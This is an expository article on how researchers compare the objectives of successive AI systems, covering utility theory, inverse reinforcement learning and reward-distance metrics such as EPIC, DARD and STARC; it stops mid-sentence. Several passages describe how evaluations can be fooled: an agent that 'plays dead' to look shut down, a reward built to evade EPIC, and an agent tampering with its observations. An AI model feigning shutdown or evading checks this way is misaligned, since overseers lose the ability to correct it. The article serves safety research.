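# Comparing the Objectives of Successive AI Systems and Inferring Utility Functions from Behaviour

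## What it means for two AI systems to share an objective

The objective of an AI system is the end that its behaviour serves, such as winning a game, satisfying a user or earning a high score from a grader. Developers often replace their systems, and the new system may differ from the old one in its objective as well as its capabilities. Nobody can read a neural network's objective off its parameters, so researchers compare objectives indirectly, using what they know of the two systems' training and behaviour, and mathematical models that connect objectives to actions. The work draws on economics, decision theory and machine learning. Its main practical use is deciding how much of the safety evidence about one system, the predecessor, still holds for the next one, the successor.

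Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, faced this decision with Claude Opus 4 and its replacement, Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* bases its argument mainly on evidence about Opus 4, including capability tests, monitoring data and alignment audits, which are searches for behaviour that departs from what developers and users intend. Anthropic designed the argument so that it could extend to later models with similar capabilities and risk profiles if they met set conditions. Opus 4.1 met the conditions but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not, so Anthropic could not rely on the Opus 4 argument for those two models.

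The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains a general version of this test for general-purpose AI (GPAI). A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause a given large-scale harm, if the new model scores no more than negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and if it knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires. The Code counts misalignment with human intent and harmful resistance to goal modification as propensities, so the exemption depends partly on a comparison of objectives, and a finding of "no known difference" is only as reliable as the developer's means of detecting one. *When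 benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) is stricter. It argues that evaluators can often reuse task definitions and scoring rules, but need new evidence for claims about a model's outputs once the tested build changes materially.

### How one system succeeds another

How much of an objective carries over to a successor depends on how the successor was made, and names are a poor guide to that. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Providers also update models without changing their names, as Kaplan points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A checklist in *Silent Updates* (2026) therefore includes the question of whether the provider repeats and republishes the safety evaluation at each update.

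The most closely related AI systems are checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters from different points in a single training run. Checkpoints matter because evaluators often have to work before a model is final. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the most capable models, based its predeployment observations of Mythos 5.2 on a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". If training continued after that snapshot, any conclusions these observations support about the released model are inferred from a predecessor.

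A fine-tuned descendant starts with its predecessor's trained parameters and receives further training, usually on narrower data. Developers also distil models by training one on the outputs of another, and merge the parameters of several models, which leaves no single predecessor to compare with the result. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that all three methods can improve capabilities while altering safety properties that developers had already established.

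Other releases begin with fresh pretraining, the first phase of training, when a model learns to predict text, and inherit no parameters. Any inference from the old model to the new one must then rely on the similarity of their training methods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an inference when it gives experience with prior models as one of four grounds for thinking it very unlikely that current models have unknown severe and pervasive misalignment. A reader's commentary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, states the underlying assumption that the earlier models behave similarly because Anthropic trained them in similar ways. Anthropic lists as a limitation that propensities might change suddenly with scale, in which case similar training would no longer be a reason to expect similar behaviour.

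Finally, a predecessor may help to build its successor by writing code, producing training data or running experiments. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into production, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR is uncertain but thinks Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a claim of improvement needs more evidence the further it extends along a chain of successors. For a single update, comparing the system before and after is enough. A claim about successors also needs evidence that they inherit the change and use it. If the process that produces the updates has changed, a claim of improvement needs a controlled comparison with the old process, from the same starting point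 and on the same budget. One release can belong to more than one of these categories, since a predecessor can write the code that fine-tunes its own descendant.

### Utility functions

To say whether an objective has changed, one needs a way to write it down. Decision theory standardly uses a utility function, which ranks outcomes by assigning each a number. An agent's choices maximise expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's degree of belief in that outcome.

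A utility function need not exist anywhere inside the agent it describes. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out four axioms on preferences between prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two prospects, with ties allowed. Transitivity requires an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, to rank A at least as high as C. Continuity requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer a gamble between A and C over B if the chance of A is high enough, and to prefer B if that chance is low enough. Independence requires the agent's preference between two prospects to stay the same when the same third prospect is mixed into both. An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, whatever its internal workings.

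The axioms fix the utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every utility by the same positive number and adds a constant. Suppose a coding assistant's utilities are 10 for finishing a job alone, 6 for asking for help and 0 for breaking something. Offered a 50% chance of finishing and a 50% chance of breaking something, it asks for help instead, because the gamble's expected utility is only 5. Doubling the utilities and adding 30 gives 50, 42 and 30, and the assistant still asks for help, because 42 is more than the gamble's 40. Squaring the original utilities keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but the assistant now takes the gamble, which has an expected utility of 50, compared with 36 for asking.

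The agent's choices do reveal the probability at which it is indifferent, which here is a 60% chance of finishing, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. The doubled and shifted numbers also give 60%. This probability measures where asking for help falls between the worst outcome and the best, and no choice the agent could make reveals anything more about the numbers. A utility of 6 in one system and 42 in its successor may therefore describe the same objective. Two systems that rank every outcome in the same order may still have different objectives, because their indifference probabilities can differ.

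### Reward, policy and return

Much of machine learning uses a different notation, suited to agents that act step by step. A reward function assigns each step a number that depends on the situation, the action and the situation that follows. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Return is the sum of the rewards along a whole course of events, with the reward at step t discounted by a factor of γ^t. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and steps are counted from t = 0. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with high expected return.

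Two robot vacuums have the same reward function but different discount factors γ, and each has enough battery to clean one room. The near room gives a reward of 1 on the first step. The far room gives nothing for two steps and then 3. With γ = 0.9, the far room's return is 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so the best policy is to clean the far room. With γ = 0.5, its return is only 0.75, so the best policy is to clean the near room. Comparing only the reward functions of two systems can therefore miss a difference in what they do.

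Expected return corresponds to expected utility in decision theory, with whole histories as the outcomes. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. Some less obvious changes also preserve the ranking, and a sensible measure of distance between reward functions has to ignore both kinds of change.

### Training objective, inferred objective, behaviour

People who say two systems have the same objective may be comparing what the developers trained them on, what an observer infers from their actions, or the actions themselves. The vacuum example shows how these three can differ.

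Suppose a developer trains two robot vacuums on identical rewards, in flats where the dirty far room always has a green door. One learns to head for dirt and the other for green doors. They behave the same way in training, but in a flat with white doors they behave differently, and an observer there would infer that they have different objectives.

Two systems can also behave the same way despite having different training objectives. If the far room's reward is cut from 3 to 2, its return with γ = 0.9 is 1.62, still more than the near room's 1, so the best policy does not change. In a larger flat where the far room gives its reward on the ninth step, discounting leaves 43% of that reward. A machine trained on 3 should still set off, for a return of 1.29, while one trained on 2 should stay near, because 0.86 is less than 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement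 Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves more generally, for the standard methods, that ambiguity about the reward is harmless while the environment stays the same, but that an inferred reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a new one.

The same behaviour can lead to different inferred objectives, because the inference requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how objectives produce actions. An observer who sees a vacuum choose the near room, and who assumes perfect optimality with γ = 0.9, concludes that the far room is worth at most 1.23. If the observer assumes γ = 0.5 instead, the upper bound is 4. Two machines with the same inferred reward may also act differently because one makes more mistakes. A more capable successor may therefore behave quite differently from its predecessor even if its objective has not changed.

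A claim that two systems behave the same also needs to specify the setting. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its test answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same parameters gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose.

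### From purchases to policies

Economists have long tried to infer people's goals from their actions. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour based on purchases rather than on satisfaction, which cannot be observed. Economists call this approach revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal a preference for the first. They are inconsistent if, on another day, they buy the second basket when they could have afforded the first.

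In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the corresponding problem for agents that act over time: given an agent's policy, find the reward function it is maximising. This is harder than inferring preferences from shopping, because an agent may take a step only for the sake of where it leads. The observer therefore has to know or assume how the environment works and how the agent discounts future rewards. Ng and Russell acknowledged in the paper that many reward functions fit the same policy; a reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits every policy.

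Skalse and Abate note that a wrong account of a demonstrator's motives does little harm when an engineer wants a machine to imitate the demonstrator, provided the imitation works. It is a problem for someone who wants to understand the motives, such as a developer comparing a model with its replacement.

### Whether AI systems have utility functions

All of this assumes that the systems have objectives in a form that can be recovered. Researchers disagree about whether they do, partly because they have different systems in mind.

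The best-known argument that capable AI systems will act as if maximising expected utility comes from Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. If a system prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each improvement, a trader can swap its apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for the original apple, gaining three pennies. Developers and markets select against systems that waste resources, so capable systems should come to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and hence to act as if maximising expected utility.

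Bales reconstructs the argument and rejects every premise. No one has found a trap of this kind for the continuity axiom. A system that violates it might pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which is strange but does not guarantee a loss. Full immunity to such traps takes computation and effort, and may not be worth it. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet their companies survive in highly competitive markets. The conclusion is also empty as it stands, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns positive utility to the acts the system performs and zero to everything else. Bales does accept the weaker claim that the pressure pushes capable systems some way towards expected-utility maximisation, and thinks utility models are informative once there are independent grounds for restricting the functions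 allowed.

For comparing versions of an AI system, the most important objection is that attributing a utility function to a system is empty. If any behaviour fits some utility function, we can always assign one to a predecessor and one to its successor, and a difference between the two may reflect only which functions we chose to fit.

In reply to critics, the online post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes the claim that the first human-level systems will act like utility maximisers from the claim that far more capable ones will, and suggests that the pressures towards such behaviour grow with capability. A commenter there argues that critics attack the wrong theorem, because the four-axiom result takes probabilities as given. Dutch book theorems, which concern bets that guarantee a loss, also derive the probabilities, so the commenter thinks they give a better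 reason to expect utility maximisers in practice.

Whether a utility function describes a present language model is partly an empirical question, because a survey with a fixed list of outcomes restricts the function enough that the model's choices could contradict it. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote 100 ladders of seven statements, each more choiceworthy than the one before, and had models choose between the rungs and 30 outside statements. A coherent model should never pick a higher rung less often than a lower one against the same alternative. Across 16 model configurations, this held for 59.5% of the comparisons on average and 80.1% at best, and larger models were not consistently more coherent. However, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that utilities fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Both results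 can be true, since a ranking can be right about most pairs and still misorder outcomes ranked close together. In that case, a modest shift between two versions of a model might be no larger than the inconsistency within each version.

People who doubt that utility functions describe AI systems well can compare the systems' dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. Dispositions do not require a single ranking of outcomes. Kaplan takes this approach.

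Inconsistency also limits how far a successor can share its predecessor's preferences. Bales considers a system with circular preferences that trains its replacement. If the replacement's preferences are transitive, it must lack at least one preference that its builder had, and it may pay for a trade that its builder would pay to reverse. A developer who trains circular preferences out of a model changes its objective in the same way.

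## Measuring the distance between two known objectives

Evaluators never know the reward functions of language models, but the simpler case in which both systems' reward functions are known still matters, because a method that infers objectives from behaviour needs a way to measure how far apart the inferred objectives are. Most of the work comes from engineers who train reward functions on human feedback and want to know how close the result is to the reward they intended. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to check such a reward: using a distance measure, training a policy on it, and turning it into a form that people can interpret.

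### Why subtraction fails

The obvious measure of the distance between two reward functions is the average absolute difference between their rewards at each step. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023) that this can overstate or understate how much the objectives differ. Doubling every reward may produce enormous differences, even though the ranking of policies stays the same. If the rewards are all tiny, reversing their signs produces only tiny differences but reverses the ranking.

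Rescaling is easy to undo, but potential shaping, which also leaves the best policies unchanged, is harder to spot. It uses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The system gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses that gain when it leaves. If states A and B have potentials of 0 and 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, shaping adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward for moving from A to B. It adds −10 for moving back, −1 for staying at B and 0 for staying at A.

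These additions cancel over a whole history, except for an amount that depends only on the starting state. A system that starts at A, moves to B and stays there collects 9, then −1 at every later step. The later steps add up to −9 after discounting, so the total is 0, the same as for a system that never leaves A. Every history that starts at B totals −10. Shaping therefore changes the return of all policies from a given starting state by the same amount. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, and that any other addition changes them for some reward and environment.

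Engineers use shaping to speed up training, for instance by rewarding a robot for getting nearer to its goal as well as for reaching it. Two versions of a system could therefore have reward functions that look unrelated but encode the same objective.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores both shaping and scale, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It is a pseudometric, meaning that it obeys symmetry and the triangle inequality but may be zero between two different functions, here those that count as the same objective. Its first stage puts each reward into a canonical form:

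C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is the average over a random action A and random states S and S′, drawn independently from distributions the evaluator chooses. Shaping lowers the average reward for leaving s by Φ(s), apart from a constant, so subtracting that average adds Φ(s) back. Adding γ times the average reward for leaving s′ cancels γΦ(s′), and the last term removes the remaining constant.

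In the two-state case, suppose the original reward is 1 for arriving at B and 0 for arriving at A, and the evaluator weights the states equally. Under the shaped reward, the average reward for leaving A is 5 and the average for leaving B is −5. The canonical reward for moving from A to B is then 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. Under the original reward, both averages are 0.5, and the canonical reward for the same move is 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5. The canonical rewards for the other moves also match.

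| Move | Original reward | Shaping | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −10 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second stage computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change ρ. The evaluator must choose how much weight each transition gets in this calculation, and this weighting is called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for opposite ones. The distance between the two rewards in the table is 0. Without the first stage, their correlation would be 0.71 and their distance 0.38.

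EPIC doesn't use information about how the environment responds to actions, so it can distinguish objectives that look identical in one setting. Gleave and colleagues designed two rewards for a three-by-three grid, Path and Cliff, that have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a longer route and accepts a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a penalty of 4. An evaluator who watched trained agents on the grid where they never slip would think the two objectives were the same, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

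### The regret bound

A distance is useful if it limits the harm from confusing one objective with another. The standard measure of harm is regret, the return lost, by the standard of one objective, when a system follows a policy chosen for another. Gleave and colleagues proved that if a system follows the best policy for R₂ instead of the best policy for R₁, its regret under R₁ is at most

16 K ‖R₁‖ D / (1 − γ)

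where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R₁‖ is the typical size of the first reward. K expresses the coverage condition. For every transition that either of the two best policies makes, K times the transition's weight in the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that the policy makes it at any given time. If one of the policies makes a transition that has no weight, no value of K is large enough and the guarantee lapses. Equal weights always meet the condition, with K no greater than the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

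The bound is loose. If the two-state system can choose at each step whether to go to A or B, its return under the original reward lies between 0 and 10. With equal weights, K is 8 and the root-mean-square reward is 0.71. At a distance of 0.01, the formula allows a regret of about 9 out of a possible 10. The result is informative mainly in the limit, since regret must go to zero as the distance does.

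No matching lower bound on regret holds in every environment. Suppose rewards depend only on the agent's state, and the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever action it takes. Every policy then earns the same return, so regret is zero even between opposite objectives. No measure computed from the rewards alone can account for this.

### What the weighting can hide

The coverage condition is easiest to see in a single choice among four outcomes, where there is no shaping across steps and the distance depends only on the correlation. Suppose the predecessor's utilities are 0, 1, 2 and 3. A successor with utilities of 10, 12, 14 and 16 has the same objective, so the distance is 0. A successor with utilities of 0, 1, 3 and 2 has swapped the top two outcomes. If all four outcomes have equal weight, ρ is 0.8 and the distance is √0.1, or about 0.32. If this successor can choose freely,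 it picks the third outcome, which gives the predecessor a utility of 2 instead of 3, a loss of a third of the range between its worst and best outcomes.

Now suppose the evaluator weights the outcomes by how often they came up in testing, with 0.49 for each of the first two and 0.01 for each of the others. The correlation rises to 0.97 and the distance shrinks to 0.12. Neither utility function has changed, and the successor still picks the wrong outcome. The problem does show up in K, which has to rise from 4 to 100 to cover an outcome with a weight of 0.01. Reporting the distance without K would hide a reversal in the situations that testing rarely reached.

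Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, to exploit this weakness. They tested it in a simulated maze where a moving point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.017 with transitions from random movement and 0.00005 with transitions from an expert, who has no reason to go near the spot. Only a mixture of the two sources included the spot often enough to give a distance of 0.40. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

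EPIC did better on rewards that nobody had designed to make it fail. In the same maze, policies trained on two learned rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true one scored about −5.5, while policies trained on two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, scored −27 and −31. The researchers found the same split when they moved the wall and trained new policies.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) applies EPIC to iterative reward design, which produces something closer to a line of successors. A language model writes a reward function, engineers train a policy on it, and the model revises the reward based on the results. Extra rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because most of these rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. The EPIC distances are further evidence of this. The benchmarks' own reference rewards turned out to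 be unreliable guides to what people want, so closeness to a written objective doesn't guarantee closeness to the intended one. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural.

### Taking the environment into account

EPIC's canonical form averages over pairs of states that the evaluator draws independently, including pairs that no single step could connect. This is harmless if the reward is a hand-written formula. A learned reward, however, is a neural network trained only on real transitions, so its output is arbitrary for impossible ones, such as a robot crossing a room in one time step.

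Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, addressed this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It keeps EPIC's second stage and changes the averages in the first:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

A model of the environment now supplies the random states. S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. The final term can still pair two states with no possible transition between them, but those states are at least near each other.

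The change made a large difference in a task where an agent has to cross a scene full of bouncing balls. One learned reward produced a policy at least as good as the one trained on the true reward. EPIC measured the distance between these two rewards as 0.69, about the same as for an unrelated reward, while DARD measured it as 0.028. With a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. The reward it rated closer to the true reward produced a policy that scored 33, while the other produced one that scored 82. DARD ranked them correctly. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works badly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward is then much larger than the real differences.

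DARD is the better choice only if the environment will stay as it is. A transition that is impossible today may become possible when the environment changes, for example when a developer gives a successor new tools or permissions. Two rewards that disagree about that transition would then lead to different behaviour.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues started from a theorem about which changes to a reward preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment. These changes are positive rescaling, potential shaping and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward among the states that an action might lead to while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 2 and 2. EPIC and DARD do not correct for redistribution.

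A STARC metric (the name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison) corrects for all three changes. It canonicalises each reward, so that rewards differing only by shaping and redistribution become identical. It normalises the result, dividing it by its own size, and then it measures how far apart the two results are. One way to canonicalise is to fix any policy, let V(s) be the expected return from state s under that policy, and replace the reward for taking action a in state s with

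E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

which is the amount by which the action does better or worse than the policy's usual conduct.

For a single choice among outcomes, an evaluator can canonicalise by shifting the utilities so that the first is 0. The utilities 10, 12, 14 and 16 become 0, 2, 4 and 6. Dividing these by their length, √56, gives the same four numbers as dividing 0, 1, 2 and 3 by √14, so the distance is 0. For the successor that swapped the top two outcomes, the distance is √2/√14, or about 0.38.

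Skalse and colleagues proved two bounds for every STARC metric. Suppose a system moves from one policy to another that R₂ ranks at least as high. The move reduces the return under R₁ by at most U × (range of R₁) × d, where d is the STARC distance and the range is the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can earn under R₁. Some move of this kind can always reduce the return under R₁ by at least L × (range of R₁) × d. U and L are positive constants that do not depend on the rewards being compared. The distance is therefore zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike.

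The lower bound is consistent with what Gleave and colleagues showed about random environments, because a STARC metric is specific to one environment. Where actions make no difference, all rewards of the kind in that example rank the policies the same way, and the STARC distance between them is zero. The bound also concerns the worst case. A successor with utilities of 1, 0, 2 and 3 has the same favourite outcome as its predecessor with 0, 1, 2 and 3, so there is no regret when all four outcomes are available. The distance is still positive, as it should be, because the two systems choose differently when only the first two are available.

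The STARC distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, and any other pseudometric that does so always lies between two fixed multiples of it. The metric is therefore unique up to constant factors, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on it substantially.

EPIC does not meet this standard. Its regret bound depends on the size of the rewards, but Skalse and colleagues argue that it should depend on the range of achievable returns. Rewards can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same return. A loss that is small relative to the rewards may then be almost everything the system could have gained, and a small EPIC distance does not rule this out. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank every policy the same way in the given environment. DARD can do this too, and nobody has proved a regret bound for it.

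The practical advantage of STARC metrics is smaller than the theoretical one. In randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards and correlated each distance with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric with the same norm. A different norm raised the STARC figure to 0.873. The choice of norms mattered far more with EPIC's canonical form, where one combination lowered the correlation to 0.052.

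In large environments an evaluator has to estimate the distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues tested this on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, using rewards whose true relations they knew. On a scale with a maximum of 2, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between the original reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance from the original was 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the original. The order is right, but the estimate for the shaped copy is much too high, probably because the method adds up absolute values and so counts all noise as distance. An evaluator who measured 0.9 between a predecessor and its successor could not tell from that number whether anything had changed. They would first need to run the same procedure on two rewards they knew to be equivalent.

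A STARC metric also depends on the environment's dynamics. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation, because the evaluator only needs to be able to sample transitions and can use those of the environment where the system will work. It is more of a problem for successive AI systems, because developers deploy a new model in settings they have not sampled, and a distance computed for the old setting gives no guarantee about regret in the new one.

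### Sparse data

All of these methods need data on many transitions, but real records contain few. A ten-by-ten grid has 100 states and at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, showed how this causes errors in EPIC. The usual estimate divides a sum of observed rewards by the expected number of transitions, so missing transitions distort the averages and some of the shaping remains. In a small example with eight states, they computed the canonical reward of one transition 1,000 times with random shaping. The result never varied with complete data, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. The unshaped reward was only 1.

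Their remedy, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds four more averages to the canonical form, chosen so that the data are likely to contain most of the transitions needed to compute them. Assuming the data include nearly all the transitions that follow the environment's natural course, they proved that SRRD's worst-case error from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. In a twenty-by-twenty grid where the agent could move only to adjacent squares, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation with no canonical form, while SRRD came much closer to the true distance of zero.

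They also used the distances to identify agents, which is closer to the problem of comparing AI systems. They computed reward functions from the recorded behaviour of several agents, then had a program use the nearest labelled examples to guess which agent had produced each one. For the strategy game StarCraft II, with the game's own score as the reward, 76.5% of guesses were correct with SRRD, compared with 67.4% with EPIC and 65.5% with plain correlation. SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type. The differences are modest, and no method got much above 63% on hospital records.

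Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these comparisons because estimating V(s) can take about as much computation as training a policy. Direct comparison was meant to avoid that computation.

### Whether the weighting is arbitrary

These distances arguably depend on the evaluator's choice of weights as much as on the objectives. Equal weights are hard to defend because most conceivable transitions will never happen, and agreement about them seems to matter little. The natural alternative is to weight each situation by its probability, but the probabilities depend on what the system does, and so on its objective, which may have changed. In the four-outcome example, the weights from past testing were accurate for the past but useless for a successor that always chose the third outcome.

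The argument for equal weights is that they test whether two objectives agree in general, not only in the situations that one policy meets. As long as every transition has some weight, the choice of weights doesn't affect whether the distance between two objectives is zero. The uniqueness theorem also implies that two STARC metrics with different weights can differ only by constant factors, though those factors may be large when some weights are very small.

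The choice of transitions made little difference to ordinary learned rewards. When Gleave and colleagues switched between random, expert and mixed transitions in their maze, the EPIC distances of the learned rewards changed by less than a factor of two in most cases and kept the same order. The choice had a large effect on the distance for Mirage, where the disagreement lay in one rarely visited place. The objection is therefore most serious for a change that safety evaluators worry about, in which a successor behaves like its predecessor except in rare, high-stakes situations. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. An evaluator could also report the distance under several weightings, including one that gives more weight to the dangerous situations.

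### Successors with a different model of the world

The other objection is that every distance described so far assumes both rewards apply to the same states. A more capable successor may divide the world up differently, and its predecessor's objective would then be undefined in its terms. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis, an ontology being an agent's model of what the world contains. In one example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Its builders then give it a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all.

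de Blanc proposed translating the utility function. The method looks for a map from states of the new model to probability distributions over states of the old one, along with a map in the other direction, such that each model can predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of the old states that it maps to.

The test case was an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best pair of maps the program found sent each end to the corresponding end, and the new middle place to the two old middle places with probability about one half each. The translated utility was 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

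Once an old objective has been translated, an evaluator can measure its distance from the new one in the usual way, but the result depends on the translation. De Blanc described this translation method as ad hoc. It works only for small models with a finite number of states, and the old and new agents must have the same sensors and possible actions.

Another approach is to compare world models only through what the agent does and observes. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) defines a pseudometric between models that share actions and observations but need not share states. Two language models that read and write text meet this condition in principle, however different they are inside. The distance is zero when every policy in a chosen class would produce the same observations in both models. If the reward changes only gradually as observations change, the error in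 expected return is at most the number of steps times the distance times the steepness of the reward. This bound can be weak. In a standard test problem, an agent listens for a tiger and then opens one of two doors, gaining 10 if it is right and losing 100 if it is wrong. The steepness there may be as high as 110, so over ten steps a distance of 0.01 permits an error of 11, which is more than the agent gains by opening the right door.

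De Blanc had already raised a drawback of defining an objective over observations. People care about the state of the world, and an agent that cares only about its observations may tamper with them.

### When not resisting shutdown survives small changes

An evaluator concerned with safety may need only one property of the predecessor to carry over, rather than the whole objective. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) studied whether an agent that does not resist shutdown still does not resist it after a small change. They chose resistance to shutdown because nearly every way of seeking power involves it. In their model, some states are safe, such as those in which the agent has switched itself off, and the agent cannot leave a safe state once it enters one.

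Their first result is about agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward. It uses a distance between decision problems, which need not have the same states. Two states are close if every action brings similar rewards in both and leads to states that are also close. Two problems are close if every state in each is close to some state in the other. Suppose that in the original problem every policy within ε of the best reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently close problem, every policy within ε/2 of the best does so in at most N + 1 steps on average, provided that no unsafe state is close to a safe one.

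The theorem fails without that condition. Gunter and colleagues add a state in which the agent "plays dead". The agent earns almost nothing there and stays put at nearly every step, but it can choose an action with a small probability of returning it to the world. If that probability is one in 1,000, the agent will look as if it has shut down for about 1,000 steps on average. Making the probability smaller can bring the altered problem as close to the original as one likes, yet all nearly optimal policies now play dead and none ever reaches a safe state. The distance is small because the difference almost never has an effect, which is also why the reweighted distance between utilities was small.

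Even with the proviso, the theorem guarantees little about real successors. The changes it allows may be extremely small. An agent that eventually shuts down may resist for a while first, and a system with a tiny chance of switching itself off at each step would count as safe. The theorem also assumes the reward is known, so it offers no protection if training has given the successor an objective its developers did not intend.

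The second result needs no reward function and applies to a fixed policy, such as a language model with fixed parameters. The states are the model's internal representations of its inputs, together with facts about the world that it cannot see. Gunter and colleagues bound how fast the probability that the model fails to shut down can rise if the inputs in deployment differ only slightly from those in testing. This bound could help a developer who moves one model to a slightly different setting. It does not extend to a successor with new parameters, because the proof assumes that the policy stays the same.

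## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about an objective

To measure the distance between the reward functions of two trained networks, an evaluator must first infer those functions from behaviour. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observer knows the system's policy, the environment's dynamics and the discount factor. Real evaluators know much less, so they cannot infer anything about the reward function that this observer could not.

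### Three models of how objectives produce behaviour

The observer needs a behavioural model, and most methods use one of three. The simplest is optimality, in which the system always takes an action with the highest value. The value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes. The probability of an action is

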